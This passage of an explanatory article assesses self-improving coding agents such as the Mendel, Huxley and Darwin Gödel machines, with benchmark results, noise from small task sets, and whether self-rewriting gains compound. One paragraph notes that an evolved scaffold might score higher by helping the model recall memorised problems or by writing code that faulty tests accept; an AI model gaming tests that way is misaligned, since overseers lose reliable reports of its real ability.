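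Liu and colleagues gave the Mendel and Huxley machines the same base model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and allowed each 200 tests and 24 edits. On 60 Polyglot tasks, the Mendel machine went from 50.8 to 93.2 percent and the Huxley machine to 77.9 percent. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, both started at 68.3 percent, and the Mendel machine reached 78.3 percent and the Huxley machine 73.3 percent.

The scaffold that the Mendel machine evolved on Polyglot also improved results on a sample from the harder SWE-bench Pro, scoring 26.7 percent compared with 16.7 percent for the starting scaffold. The Huxley machine's scaffold did worse than the starting one, at 13.3 percent. With the stronger model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the Mendel scaffold solved 96.9 percent of the full Polyglot benchmark.

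These are large gains from just 24 edits, but luck may partly explain their size. When Liu and colleagues removed the comparisons between agents but kept those between tasks, the Mendel machine scored 74.6 percent on Polyglot, slightly below the Huxley machine, which makes neither kind of comparison. Unless comparing two tasks lowers scores by itself, this suggests that scores can differ by a few points from run to run. Liu and colleagues ran few repeats because of the expense.

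### Predicting which edits will work

Testing uses most of the budget in these systems, so an agent that could recognize a good edit in advance would improve much faster. Darzi and colleagues tried to give a coding agent this ability. In each run, they first made and tested 96 edits, then fitted a simple formula that predicted an edit's success from its parent's score and eight numbers summarizing the text of the edit. In each of the next 24 steps, the agent proposed eight edits and tested only the one with the highest predicted score.

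The formula's predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.18 to 0.34 with measured results, so they were better than guessing but often wrong. The trial edits also used about two-thirds of the tests or more. With the same total number of tests, the final agents did slightly better than those from the Huxley machine's method. With GPT-4o, they solved 87 percent of a set of short Python exercises, compared with 85.1 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the scores were 86.6 and 86.5 percent.

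Even so, this study is among the most informative about compounding, because Darzi and colleagues repeated each experiment twelve times and scored the final agents on tasks they had not used to select those agents. They also reported the gain from the first step, so it can be compared with the gains from later steps.

| Model and tasks | Start | After the first step | After 24 steps | Gain from the first step | Average gain from each later step |
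|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Python exercises | 81.2% | 82.3% | 87.0% | 1.1 points | 0.20 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Python exercises | 82.3% | 83.8% | 86.6% | 1.5 points | 0.12 points |
| GPT-4o, Polyglot | 22.0% | 25.2% | 28.4% | 3.2 points | 0.14 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Polyglot | 57.4% | 60.1% | 65.2% | 2.7 points | 0.22 points |

In all four cases, the first step gained at least five times as much as the average later step. This looks much more like the supercompiler that runs out of improvements than like a process with *k* above 1. But the scaffold was only a prompt and a loop that wrote a solution, ran the tests and tried once more, so it may not have had much room for improvement.

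### Trouble with the measuring stick

A percentage score is a poor measure of growth. It can't go above 100, and the last few tasks are often the hardest. An agent that goes from 70 to 80 percent may have improved more than one that goes from 10 to 20. So shrinking gains in score don't prove that gains in ability are shrinking. And once an agent scores 97 percent on a benchmark, that benchmark can't show whether the agent is still getting better.

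Scores on small sets of tasks are noisy. An agent with a true success rate of 50 percent on tasks of this kind will often score from 43 to 57 percent on a sample of 60. A system that makes dozens of agents and keeps the best will tend to pick one that was lucky as well as good. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best Polyglot agent scored 38 percent on the 50 tasks used to select it, but only 30.7 percent on the full benchmark. The starting agent scored about 14 percent on both, so roughly a third of the apparent gain disappeared. The Mendel machine, by contrast, scored 93 percent on both the sample and the full benchmark.

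According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. A model that remembers a solution raises the scores of both the old and new scaffolds, so memory alone can't explain the whole difference between them. But a new scaffold might score higher by helping the model recall what it has seen, or by producing code in the style that the faulty tests accept.

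Some of the gains carry over to other tasks. Wang and colleagues tested their best SWE-bench agent on 207 tasks from a related benchmark that were not used during its evolution. It solved 40.1 percent, compared with 34.8 percent for the original agent it evolved from. This modest improvement put it about level with the leading human-designed scaffold, which scored 39.6 percent with the same model.

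### What the agents couldn't rewrite

All these systems rewrote their scaffolds, and none of them rewrote its base model or its tests.

| System | What it rewrote | What stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Taught Optimizer | The program that improves code | Base model and scoring |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | The agent's code | Base model, tests and the rule for choosing a parent |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code | Base model, tests, parent choice and the step that suggests improvements |
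| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The agent's code | Base model, tests and search method |
| Hyperagents | The agent's code and its improver | Base model, tests and, in the main experiments, parent choice |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | The agent's code | Base model, tests and the three kinds of edit |
| Darzi and colleagues' agent | A prompt and a short control loop | Base model, tests and the prediction formula |

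The fixed base model probably matters most. On similar sets of SWE-bench tasks, the Darwin machine's starting agent scored 20 percent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the Huxley machine's scored 40 percent with GPT-5 mini, and the Mendel machine's scored 68.3 percent with Qwen3.6. The starting scaffolds may have differed somewhat, but most of this rise must have come from better models. The rise is larger than the gain any of the three machines made by rewriting itself, and it came from companies that train models, not from the self-rewriting loop.

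A better scaffold can still greatly improve what a model achieves, as the Darwin machine's scaffold did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But once the scaffold gets nearly everything it can out of the model, further editing adds little. Zhang, Hu and colleagues note that their system could in principle rewrite the code that trains its base model, but they didn't try this because training a model takes too much computing power. AI already does part of that work inside the leading laboratories, where each round of improvement includes a training run.

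A better experiment could measure compounding directly. Researchers could save the improver after 10, 20, 40 and 80 rounds, then give each saved version the same simple agent to improve, the same budget and a fresh set of difficult tasks. If each version improved the agent more than the previous one did, and by a growing margin, that would be evidence of acceleration. *Hyperagents* made one comparison of this kind, between an original improver and an experienced one, and the experienced one did much better. That shows the improver got better, but testing whether its progress was accelerating would take at least three versions.
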